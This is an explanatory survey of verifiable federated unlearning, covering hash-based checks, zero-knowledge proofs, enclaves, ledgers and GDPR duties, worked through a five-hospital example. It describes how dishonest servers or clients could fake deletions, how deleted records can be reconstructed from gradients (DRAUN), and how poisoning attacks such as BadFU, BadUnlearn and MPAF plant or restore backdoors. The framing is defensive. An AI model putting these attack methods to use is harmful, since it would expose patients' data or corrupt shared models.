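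Another goal in VeriFUL is reversibility, which means a client can change its mind and have its contribution restored. This requires keeping versions of the old model. A departing hospital wants those copies destroyed, and a federation can't both destroy them and offer reversibility.

### Checking a sum from the hashes of its parts

*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (March 2026), presents VerFU, a scheme for networks in which drones act as servers for vehicles, cameras and phones that often move out of range. A departing client can check the server's work without keeping any of its original data.

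VerFU relies on a linear homomorphic hash, which makes it possible to compute the hash of a sum from the hashes of the numbers being added. In its simplest form, it raises a fixed number to the power of the input, for instance $h(x) = 2^x$, so multiplying the hashes of 3 and 4 gives the hash of 7. An ordinary hash scrambles its input, so its hashes of 3 and 4 would not help in finding its hash of 7.

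Suppose two remaining clients send updates of 3 and 4, and the departing client's updates so far add up to 5. The correct result is $3 + 4 - 5 = 2$. The three hashes are 8, 16 and 32, and

$$\frac{8 \times 16}{32} = 4 = 2^2 = h(2)$$

Someone who has only the hashes can therefore check the result. In this simple form, however, anyone could work back from 32 to 5. To prevent that, a real scheme can keep only the remainders after division by a very large prime number. With the toy prime 23, the hashes become 8, 16 and 9. The product of 8 and 16 leaves a remainder of 13, and dividing by 9 gives 4 again, because $4 \times 9 = 36$ also leaves 13. A server that skipped the subtraction would return 7, whose hash is 13 instead of 4. With a large enough prime, nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from its hash, which is known as the discrete logarithm problem. For a model with many weights,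 each weight $k$ gets its own base $g_k$, and the hash is the product of all the powers:

$$h(v) = \prod_k g_k^{\,v[k]}$$

A round with a deletion then works as follows:

1. Each remaining client hashes its current update. The departing client hashes the sum of all the updates it has ever sent.
2. Each client sends the server a commitment to its hash, which works like a sealed envelope: the client can open it later but cannot change what is inside. The server passes the commitments on to everyone.
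3. Each client encrypts its update or its sum with the Paillier system, which lets the server add and subtract numbers without decrypting them. It attaches the sign $+1$ if it is staying and $-1$ if it is leaving.
4. The server adds and subtracts the encrypted values and sends the encrypted result to all clients, which share a decryption key.
5. The clients open their commitments. The departing client checks each one, combines the hashes according to their signs and compares the outcome with the hash of the decrypted result.

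Xu and colleagues prove that a server returning any other result has only a negligible chance of passing. The proof assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute and that nobody can change a commitment after making it. Anyone who holds the commitment scheme's secret trapdoor can open a commitment to any value, so the server must not set up the scheme.

### What VerFU leaves unchecked

A correct subtraction still leaves the deletion incomplete. If the fifth client in the five-client example left in the third round, VerFU would move the parameter from 1.5 to 0.2 and the hashes would match, but three rounds of retraining without that client would give 0.875. Xu and colleagues rely on ordinary training to repair the model. In their tests, accuracy fell by at most 1.3% after a deletion and recovered within two to four rounds. The tests do not measure how much of the departed clients' influence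 is left.

VerFU also assumes that all clients are honest. A server that controls one remaining client could have it send an update equal to the departing client's total, which would cancel the deletion. Every hash would still match, because the server would have added and subtracted correctly. The server could read the total despite the encryption, because the client it controls has the shared key.

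The departing client could also cheat by inventing a history for the server to subtract, as in the forged requests described earlier. The encryption makes this harder to catch, because an honest server cannot see what it is subtracting.

The check also does not establish which model is in use, because only departing clients run it and the remaining clients adopt the model they receive without checking it. As with marker tests, the clients would have to compare hashes to find out whether the server sent everyone the same model.

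### What the check costs

Xu and colleagues simulated 500 devices, of which 20 took part in each of 100 rounds. They trained LeNet on MNIST and on EMNIST, a similar dataset that includes letters. They compared VerFU with a zero-knowledge proof of training and with proof of learning, in which a verifier repeats selected training steps from saved models and batches.

| Method | Verification time, MNIST | Verification time, EMNIST | Data sent, MNIST |
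|---|---|---|---|
| VerFU | 11.5 s | 12.1 s | 74 MB |
| Proof of learning | 104 s | 1,138 s | 12 MB |
| Proof of learning with encryption | 17,416 s | 191,565 s | 854 MB |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 1,831 s | 24,747 s | 147 MB |

VerFU's verification time excludes encryption. When a tenth of the devices left, a device's total computing time on MNIST was 2,089 seconds, almost all of it spent on encryption and decryption. Without encryption, the clients would send only 6.2 MB and the hash check would still work, but the server would see their updates, as it does in ordinary federated learning. Part of VerFU's advantage also comes from proving less, since it checks one sum while the other methods check the training itself.

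### A formal definition of verified deletion

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, by Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, defines verified deletion as a game against a single dishonest server that holds all the data. Whenever the server adds or deletes records, it publishes hashes of its dataset and model, with a proof that it updated both using the agreed algorithm. After a deletion, the user also receives a proof that the record is no longer in the dataset.

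The server wins the game if all its proofs are valid, it has proved the deletion of record $d$ in update $k$, and $d$ is back in the dataset $D_\ell$ after a later update $\ell$. A scheme is secure if, for every server with realistic computing power,

$$P(\text{all proofs are valid},\; d \text{ deleted in update } k,\; d \in D_\ell \text{ for some } \ell > k) \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security level, roughly the length of the cryptographic keys, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$. Users never see the datasets, so the definition also requires an extractor, a procedure that could reconstruct them from the server's inputs and random choices. This rules out a server that produces valid proofs without real datasets.

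The definition also covers the period after the deletion, so a server that removes a record and later restores it does not satisfy the definition. Someone therefore has to check the proof of every later update. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that an auditor could do this for all users.

They also note that their definition does not cover a server that creates a fake user and adds the deleted data again under a new identifier, since this counts as a different record in the game. A public log of added records could reveal this in principle, but an identical record might also belong to an honest user. The definition also does not require the server to answer queries with its newest model.

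### Zero-knowledge proofs on very small models

Eisenhofer and colleagues used SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The prover first has to translate the whole program into millions of small equations, so proofs of training take a lot of computation. In one test, they deleted ten of the 100 records used to train a linear regression with ten features. Proving the retraining took 4 minutes 58 seconds on a server with 256 GB of memory, and checking the proof took 1 minute 48 seconds. Proving deletion by gradient ascent took 53 seconds. Proving the original training of a network with four hidden neurons took more than 24 minutes.

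*zkUnlearner* is faster but works at a similar scale. It proved one training step on 50 records in 0.94 seconds, for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs (around 40 weights). The proof was 192 bytes and took 0.2 seconds to check. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours.

In this scheme the server commits to its dataset once and never changes it, so it can't secretly add new records. Each record has a bit that is 1 if the record counts and 0 if its owner has deleted it, and the proof multiplies the record's contribution by that bit. The commitment hides which records owners have deleted and how many.

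The scheme makes forging harder by not letting the server choose the batches. With 1,023 remaining records and batches of ten, a server that chooses freely can search about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches for one that imitates the deleted record. When a verifiable random function determines the batches, the server has only about 103 to search per pass through the data. Such a function produces random numbers together with a proof that nobody manipulated them. This restriction does not help if another record has almost the same gradient as the deleted one. The scheme can detect such a record, but deleting it might harm an innocent owner.

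In federated learning the server does not have the data, so the clients must prove that they computed their updates correctly, which is hard for a phone. According to *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025), proving even moderate-scale training is orders of magnitude more demanding than proving a single prediction. *ZK-APEX* (2025) therefore replaces full unlearning with an approximate method that is easier to prove. Both papers address the reverse problem, in which a provider wants proof that clients removed data from their personalised models.

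The best indication of how long proving takes in a federation is the LeNet comparison by Xu and colleagues, where it took about half an hour on MNIST and almost seven hours on EMNIST. Hospitals could wait that long for an occasional deletion, but LeNet is tiny by current standards. Deletion should be easier to prove when the server works only from stored updates, because the clients would not have to prove any new training.

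### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. Intel's is called SGX. Before sending anything, a client requests remote attestation, a signed report on the program in the enclave. In *Voltran* (2024), which combines federated updates inside SGX, the report confirms which program is running, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it is in an enclave on a genuine SGX machine. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) explains that anyone can check such a report with Intel's public key.

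*Papaya* (2021) is a well-documented federated example. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and the hash of the compiled program in advance, so outsiders can rebuild the program and confirm the hash. When a client joins a round, the server forwards the enclave's signed report. The client continues only if the report contains the expected program hash and settings, so a server that loads a different program gets no updates.

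All three systems use the enclave to combine updates, not to unlearn them. The same steps could show clients that the server had loaded an agreed deletion program. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a single-server system by Weng and colleagues that does this with SISA retraining.

Enclaves run at close to normal speed, but their memory is limited. When a program needs more, SGX encrypts data and moves it to ordinary memory, which slows the work down. Nguyen and colleagues consider most current enclaves unsuitable for large models and expect them to handle parts of a model or the aggregation step. They also point out that attestation shows which code the enclave started with but doesn't show that it finished without interference. Information can leak through side channels, such as the timing of memory access. If the program can't tell which saved state is the latest, a server might also give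 the enclave a genuine one from before the deletion request.

Hardware enclaves come closer to preventing extra copies than the other techniques discussed here. If clients encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can read them, the server never has a usable copy, and the enclave can destroy the key. But the enclave must release each global model to the clients, and any client can keep a copy.

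### Shared ledgers

A ledger that several parties run together, such as a private blockchain, stores entries in order and makes later changes obvious. Nguyen and colleagues propose a shared log of this kind, with the encrypted files kept elsewhere. The entries show when a client asked for deletion and when the server answered, which helps establish whether the server met the one-month deadline. If the server also records a hash of every model it releases, clients can detect whether it has sent them different versions.

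*Federated Learning with Blockchain-Enhanced Machine Unlearning* (2024) goes further and describes the record as confirming that the server carried out requests accurately. Its smart contracts, programs that run on the ledger, check requests automatically. But a ledger only preserves what its users enter, so a server can permanently record the hash of an unchanged model and label it "unlearned".

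*Federated TrustChain* (2024) tested a ledger with federated training and unlearning of large language models. Setting up the network took about 42 seconds and ordinary federated training took 30 seconds per round, so setup adds negligible time over 1,000 rounds. Each later entry also takes time because the parties must agree on it. A ledger proves much less than a zero-knowledge proof, but it can work with much larger models because a hash is short whatever the model's size.

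A permanent record can also conflict with a right to erasure. *Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning* (2024) uses chameleon hashes, which let the holder of a secret key change an entry without changing its hash. This could let a federation erase a departed client's entries, but whoever holds the key could also rewrite the evidence.

### Why a certificate is not proof

A certificate is not evidence that the server ran the certified algorithm, as Eisenhofer and colleagues stress. Ng and colleagues, however, discuss certified and verifiable unlearning together and say that certificates give users strong guarantees that deletion is effective.

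Inspecting the model does not show whether the server carried out the deletion, because the algorithm adds random noise. In the five-client example, certified unlearning added noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 to a parameter whose value was 1. If the released parameter is 3, the server may have drawn the noise honestly, or it may have chosen 3 for its own benefit.

A zero-knowledge proof could cover the noise, but the random seed could not be public. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat the algorithm as deterministic and allow its seed to be part of the public settings. In certified unlearning, anyone could use a public seed to recalculate the noise and subtract it. The server would have to keep the noise secret and still prove that it was random. A verifiable random function might make this possible.

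In the decentralised method by Wu, Tao and colleagues, which has no server, the departing client itself calculates the correction, adds the noise and sends the result through the network for the other clients to apply. The departing client knows the correction is genuine but can't see whether anyone applied it.

### Evidence that reveals the deleted data

Some evidence of deletion exposes the deleted records. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes financial institutions that train an anti-fraud model together and must make it forget outdated transactions. For each deleted record, the client sends an auditor the difference between the record's gradients in the old and new models.

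A simple case shows why this is risky. In a linear model with squared error, a record's gradient is proportional to the prediction error times the record's features. Suppose the features are 2 and 6, and the error is 0.1 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one. The gradients are (0.2, 0.6) and (1.2, 3.6), and their difference is (−1, −3). The auditor therefore learns that the second feature is three times the first without seeing the record.

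Neural networks mix the features more thoroughly, so the auditor trains a second network to recover them. The auditor needs similar images of its own and a server that will calculate their gradients in both models. It compresses the differences between the two models' gradients to their most informative directions, then trains the network to learn which images produce which differences. Finally, it applies the network to the client's evidence. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions had a pixel error more than 88% lower than those of an earlier attack.

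Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a defence that changes the direction of each gradient difference but keeps its length, because the auditor checks only the length. The auditor would then rely on a single number that a dishonest client could invent. As printed, the check also accepts any difference whose length is below a limit, so an unchanged model passes because its difference is zero.

If clients do the unlearning themselves, the server can reconstruct deleted data from the updates they send, even without asking for evidence. An ordinary update mixes the effects of all the client's records, while a deletion update singles out the records the client wants to hide. *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2025) assumes a server that follows the protocol but studies the updates it receives. The server knows how many records the client is deleting and their labels, but not which unlearning method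 the client uses.

The server starts with random images in place of the deleted and retained records. It simulates two kinds of unlearning: one only increases the error on the deleted images, and the other also reduces the error on the retained ones. It compares both simulated updates with the real one, keeps the closer match and adjusts the images to improve it. After many repetitions, the images used in place of the deleted records resemble the originals.

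Lamri and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with five unlearning methods. In their examples, an earlier attack designed for single servers recovered nothing recognisable, while the images DRAUN reconstructed closely resembled the deleted ones. DRAUN does not apply to methods in which the server works only from stored updates, although the server could try to reconstruct data directly from those updates.

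Encrypting the updates, as VerFU does, blocks this attack as long as the server doesn't have the key. A zero-knowledge proof blocks the auditor's attack because it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Neither prevents a client from comparing the global models before and after the deletion. Even if the server in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* had proved every deletion correct, the attacker would still have recovered the deleted sums.

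### Copies that no proof can rule out

Copying a file leaves no trace in the original, so no calculation on the new model can show that the old one is gone. Proofs of secure erasure exist for small devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory and asks for it back, which leaves no room for anything else. This works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, and the operator of a data centre can always attach another disk. The remaining clients also have their own copies of earlier global models.

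Auditors can examine things a proof can't cover, such as backups, access logs and retention settings, and can ask staff how the old models are stored. They can also compare the hash of the model in service with the one in the proof. In VeriFUL's example of a cancer-treatment network, the hospitals agree beforehand on who will do the checking and what evidence they need. But auditors can inspect only the systems they know about, so they would miss a copy on an undisclosed machine.

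Legal duties make hiding a copy riskier. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Regulators can demand access to its premises and equipment, and fines for violating the right to erasure can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These duties apply to a model only if it contains personal data, which is often disputed. A contract between the hospitals and the server's operator can avoid that dispute by listing what the operator must destroy, including old models, stored updates and backups. It can also require the operator to sign a statement that it has destroyed them. The statement makes the operator liable if a copy turns up later, though it does not prove that the copies are gone.

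## Choosing defences that work together

Ng and colleagues describe four complementary groups of defences for federated unlearning: filters against poisoning, certified and verifiable unlearning, techniques that limit what an adversary can infer, and cryptographic protocols or ledgers. But some of these defences interfere with each other. Encrypting updates to hide them from a curious server also prevents the server's filters from inspecting them, and the stored updates that help a server recover from an attack may contain traces of the data it has to delete.

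An example with five hospitals shows where the conflicts arise. Each hospital has 10,000 records, and together they train a diagnostic model, with a contracted company running the server. Hospital A asks to delete 850 of its records because the patients have withdrawn consent. It will stay in the federation with its other 9,150.

### Accepting the request

The company should first check that the 850 hashes are on the list Hospital A committed to before training. This check doesn't show why the hospital chose these records, so an independent auditor should also look at the mix of diagnoses. If a tenth of the hospital's records show a disease and patients withdraw regardless of their diagnosis, about 85 of the 850 should show it, with roughly a 95% chance of a number between 68 and 102. A request with 300 such records needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as the end of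 a study at one clinic.

An ordinary mix of diagnoses does not rule out a backdoor, because BadFU worked in a federation of this size with as many poisoned records.

Refusing a suspicious request protects the other hospitals but may deny 850 patients their rights. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, and an odd mix of diagnoses hardly proves either. The company should accept the request and have the auditor inspect the records at the hospital while retraining begins.

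A waiting period between removals, like the one in *FedUP*, would delay honest requests too. A wait of ten rounds fits within the one-month legal deadline if a round takes a day, but not if it takes a week.

### Choosing the scope and method

Removing everything Hospital A contributed would defeat BadFU, but the federation would lose a fifth of its 50,000 records. Deleting only the 850 records, 1.7% of the total, is the better default. Retraining from scratch suits this federation because all five hospitals can take part again and the company needs no stored updates.

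The French data protection authority, CNIL, also considers retraining the most effective method. Under its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), a developer can handle several requests in one periodic retraining and refuse to retrain if the cost is disproportionate. One of its examples is a public figure who wants to be removed from a large language model. Five hospitals with a small model and sensitive health data would find it much harder to argue that the cost is disproportionate.

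If retraining takes longer than a month, the company can extend the deadline by up to two months, as long as it tells the patients. CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs in the meantime. Filtering does little here because every hospital has the weights.

A backdoor alert after retraining would be a warning sign, and so would a loss of accuracy too large to result from deleting 1.7% of the data. The company can then train a second model without Hospital A and release it while the auditor investigates. This model contains neither the 850 records nor any poison from Hospital A, so it meets the deadline and removes the suspected backdoor. But if Hospital A is the only one that treats a rare disease, doctors at the other hospitals need to know that the temporary model is unreliable for that disease.

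### Secure aggregation in the recovery rounds

During retraining, the company can either see each hospital's update or use secure aggregation, which shows it only the total. In the usual form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 3, 4 and 5. The first and second share the mask 10, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 2. They send

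$$3+10+7=20, \qquad 4-10+2=-4, \qquad 5-7-2=-4$$

The three numbers add up to 12, the correct total, because every mask cancels. Real systems use much larger masks and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so each masked update looks random. If the third hospital loses its connection before sending, its masks no longer cancel, and the total is 16 instead of 7. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, and the remaining clients can combine enough pieces to remove the leftover masks.

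Secure aggregation makes it much harder for the server to use attacks like DRAUN, which reconstruct deleted records from one client's update. It also disables the median, Krum, limits on update size and FLDetector's history check, because they all need individual updates. If the third hospital sends 500 instead of 5, the server gets a total of 507 and may suspect an attack, but cannot tell which hospital is responsible. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* lists outlier checks as a defence against poisoning and secure aggregation as a defence against leaks, but does not discuss how a server could use both.

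There are several compromises:

- The server can add up updates in small groups and take the median of the group averages. Five hospitals form only two groups, and the median of two numbers is just their average, so this needs many more clients.
- Each client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update is below an agreed size. This stops crude attacks, but not BadFU, whose attacker trains normally on its poisoned records.
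- The hospitals can encrypt their updates for an enclave that runs the filters and releases only the average and any warnings. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such hardware for urgent work on small or medium-sized models, which fits this case.
- The company can see every update, under a contract that forbids it to reconstruct records and lets the auditor check.

The enclave is the best choice if the model fits inside it, because the filters keep working and the company doesn't see the updates. If it doesn't fit, the contract is a reasonable substitute in a federation of five known institutions, where an undetected backdoor could harm patients at all of them.

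If the company can see updates, it shouldn't restart from the original initial model. Suppose each hospital takes one training step per round on all its data. In the first round, Hospital A's average gradient was $\bar g_{\text{old}}$ with 10,000 records and is now $\bar g_{\text{new}}$ with 9,150. Anyone with both can calculate

$$10{,}000\,\bar g_{\text{old}} - 9{,}150\,\bar g_{\text{new}}$$

which is the sum of the gradients of the 850 deleted records. With many small steps per round the result is only approximate, but it still singles out the patients who withdrew. New random starting weights prevent this subtraction.

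They also make BadUnlearn easier to spot. Networks trained from different starting points normally end up with quite different weights, so an honest update is unlikely to point towards the old model. If one hospital's updates keep doing so, the company should leave them out and ask the hospital to repeat the step with the auditor present. An attacker who re-teaches the old behaviour through training data would not produce this pattern, so the company still needs a backdoor scan before release.

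### Telling the other hospitals

The four other hospitals have copies of the old model, so somebody has to tell them to delete it. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to notify everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends encouraging anyone who received an earlier version of a model to delete or replace it. Notifying the hospitals also lets them compare hashes of the new model and check that it still works for their patients.

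But a hostile hospital that wants to retaliate can also use it to identify which two models to compare. A fixed schedule reduces this problem. If the company retrains every month, adding new records and removing withdrawn ones, it can send the same message each time, with a version number, a hash and an instruction to delete the previous version. The company doesn't need to disclose who asked for a deletion or how many records the request covered.

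This protection is limited in a small federation. Each hospital knows whether it made a request, so a curious one has only four others to suspect. It can still compare the two models, although new records and new starting weights should make the comparison harder to interpret. The schedule requires 12 training runs a year, which may be practical for a small diagnostic model but not for a large one.

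If the hospitals report different hashes, or one of them finds that predictions for its patients have worsened, the company should delay the release. The old model, which is still influenced by the data of patients who withdrew, would then stay in use. The company can avoid this by releasing the model trained without Hospital A, if that model passes the same tests. If it fails, patient safety may justify keeping the old model for a few more weeks, and the company should tell the patients who withdrew why there is a delay.

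### Checking the deletion and destroying the history

A marker is of little use to Hospital A because the hospital could not know in advance which 850 patients would withdraw, and a marker spread across all its records would survive in the other 9,150. The auditor should instead check the procedure by recalculating the averages from updates that each hospital has signed. Recalculating them for all 200 rounds involves 1,000 updates, but this is far less work than producing a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training.

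The auditor also has to visit Hospital A to check that it left the 850 records out of its training, because even a perfect log from the company would not show whether it had. If the averages don't match, or the hash of the model in use differs from the one in the log, the company should withdraw the model and repeat the retraining, at its own expense if the contract says so.

This audit, FedRecover and most checks for suspicious behaviour all need stored updates. Deleting only Hospital A's updates would not fully remove its patients' influence, which has also spread to the other hospitals' updates and the old global models.

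The legal position depends on whether these files contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used.

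The EDPB accepts successful tests as evidence of resistance only to the attacks they cover, so a good score on a membership test is not enough on its own. The EDPB also expects authorities to consider who has access to the model. One that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

The opinion concerns models and does not deal specifically with stored updates from a federation. But the same reasoning should apply to them, and individual updates may reveal more than the final model. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* warns against assuming that exchanged updates are anonymous and notes that local models are more likely to disclose their training data early in training. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, advises organisations to assess the risk that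 an attacker sees one client's update or watches the model change over time. If a company stores the full history, an intruder could do both.

Answering future deletion requests is a weak reason to keep everything. According to CNIL, a developer that cannot identify the people in its training data does not have to keep the data just to answer their requests later. Security is a better reason, but only for as long as someone needs the history for a check.

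It is less clear how quickly old copies must be deleted. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports inconsistent practices for deleting personal data from back-ups. The EDPB may consider further guidance on back-ups, including what "without undue delay" means for them. It also found that some organisations anonymised data ineffectively instead of deleting it. Removing Hospital A's name from its stored updates would probably be an example of ineffective anonymisation.

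The hospitals can reduce the conflict by agreeing on an order of steps:

1. Before retraining, the company scans the old model for backdoors, in case the request is an attempt to remove evidence.
2. It encrypts the old history and splits the key with the auditor, so that neither can read the files alone.
3. During the recovery rounds and the audit, they open only the parts they need for a check.
4. Once the new model has passed, they destroy the key and keep only the signed log and the hashes.

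Destroying the key also makes encrypted back-ups unreadable, provided nobody saved an unencrypted copy. The company can still detect attacks, because retraining has produced a new history without the 850 records. If the scan in the first step finds a backdoor, the company may be able to keep the relevant files longer, since the right to erasure has an exception for legal claims.

Being able to retrain may also help the hospitals if an authority finds that they trained on some records unlawfully. The EDPB says authorities can order part of a dataset erased or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. When judging whether the measure is proportionate, authorities may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

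### Why phones need different choices

The hospitals' plan depends on knowing who the clients are. On a network of phones, an attacker may be able to create fake clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) explain in *Fake or Compromised?* that one computer can run many simulated Android phones, each fully under the attacker's control. Studies of such attacks typically assume that more than 10% of clients are fake. Services such as Google's keyboard have protections against mass registration, so an attacker would have to take over real phones, which costs more. Studies of that case assume the attacker controls less than 1% of clients.

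Some attackers could combine the two by taking over a few real devices and using their data to generate realistic training data for many fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues consider this plausible for internet-connected cameras and routers, because criminals already sell access to hijacked devices.

Fake clients need very little information. In an attack called MPAF, each one sends

$$\lambda(\theta' - \theta_t)$$

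where $\theta_t$ is the current global model, $\theta'$ is a random model that performs badly, and $\lambda$ makes the update large. An attacker who replaced $\theta'$ with a saved copy of a poisoned model would have a simple version of BadUnlearn.

Secure aggregation in groups is more practical with phones. If a share $f$ of the phones is fake and the server forms random groups of $g$, the probability that a group contains no fakes is about

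$$(1-f)^g$$

If 3% of phones are fake and each group has ten phones, 74% of groups contain no fakes, so the median of the group averages should still limit the damage. If 10% are fake, only 35% of groups contain no fakes, and the median offers little protection. Groups of five raise this to 59%, but each phone's update is then mixed with only four others. A dishonest server that controls nine fake phones in a group of ten can also subtract their updates from the total to learn the tenth phone's update.

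| Stage | Five hospitals under contract | Millions of phones |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Match the hashes and let an auditor inspect the records | Confirm that the request comes from the right device or account |
| Scope and method | Delete the chosen records and retrain | Leave the phone's whole contribution out of the next scheduled retraining |
| Recovery rounds | Filter individual updates, preferably in an enclave | Combine small groups securely and limit the size of updates |
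| Release | Send a hash and have each hospital confirm that it deleted the old model | Replace the old model through an automatic update |
| Evidence | Audit the log, then destroy the history | Publish hashes of the model and the server's program for outside experts to check |

Retraining with phones means using whichever ones are available, because past participants are hard to call back, as Liu and colleagues note. Removing a phone's whole contribution barely affects the model, whereas removing a hospital's could take away a fifth of the data. The rule still fails against an attacker with two phones.

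Checking identities can also conflict with privacy. A server that registers every phone can keep out more fake clients, but it also learns who took part. It could instead check each device when it joins and give it a temporary credential that isn't linked to the owner's account, but it then couldn't find that phone's old updates when the owner asks for deletion. Using differential privacy from the start of training helps in this case, and its noise does less damage when the server averages thousands of updates.

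### Evidence from real federations

The attacks on federated unlearning described so far were all simulated, mostly with public datasets. They show what an attacker could do under the tested conditions, but not how often anyone attempts such an attack.

Nguyen and colleagues mention Google's keyboard and a network of US cancer centres as live examples of federated training, not unlearning. Their account of a hospital withdrawing a patient's data is an illustration, so it does not show that a working federation can do this on request.

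Real systems may also have weaker defences than the ones researchers test. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule federated applications used in practice. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that the server uses the median or any other filter, and should ask before signing the contract.

The hospital should also ask for a rehearsal. It could add a few hundred artificial records with a harmless marker to a test version of the model, confirm that the marker works, and then request the records' deletion. A marker suits this test because the hospital knows beforehand which records it will delete. The rehearsal would show how long retraining takes, whether the other hospitals replace their old copies, and whether the auditor gets a complete log.
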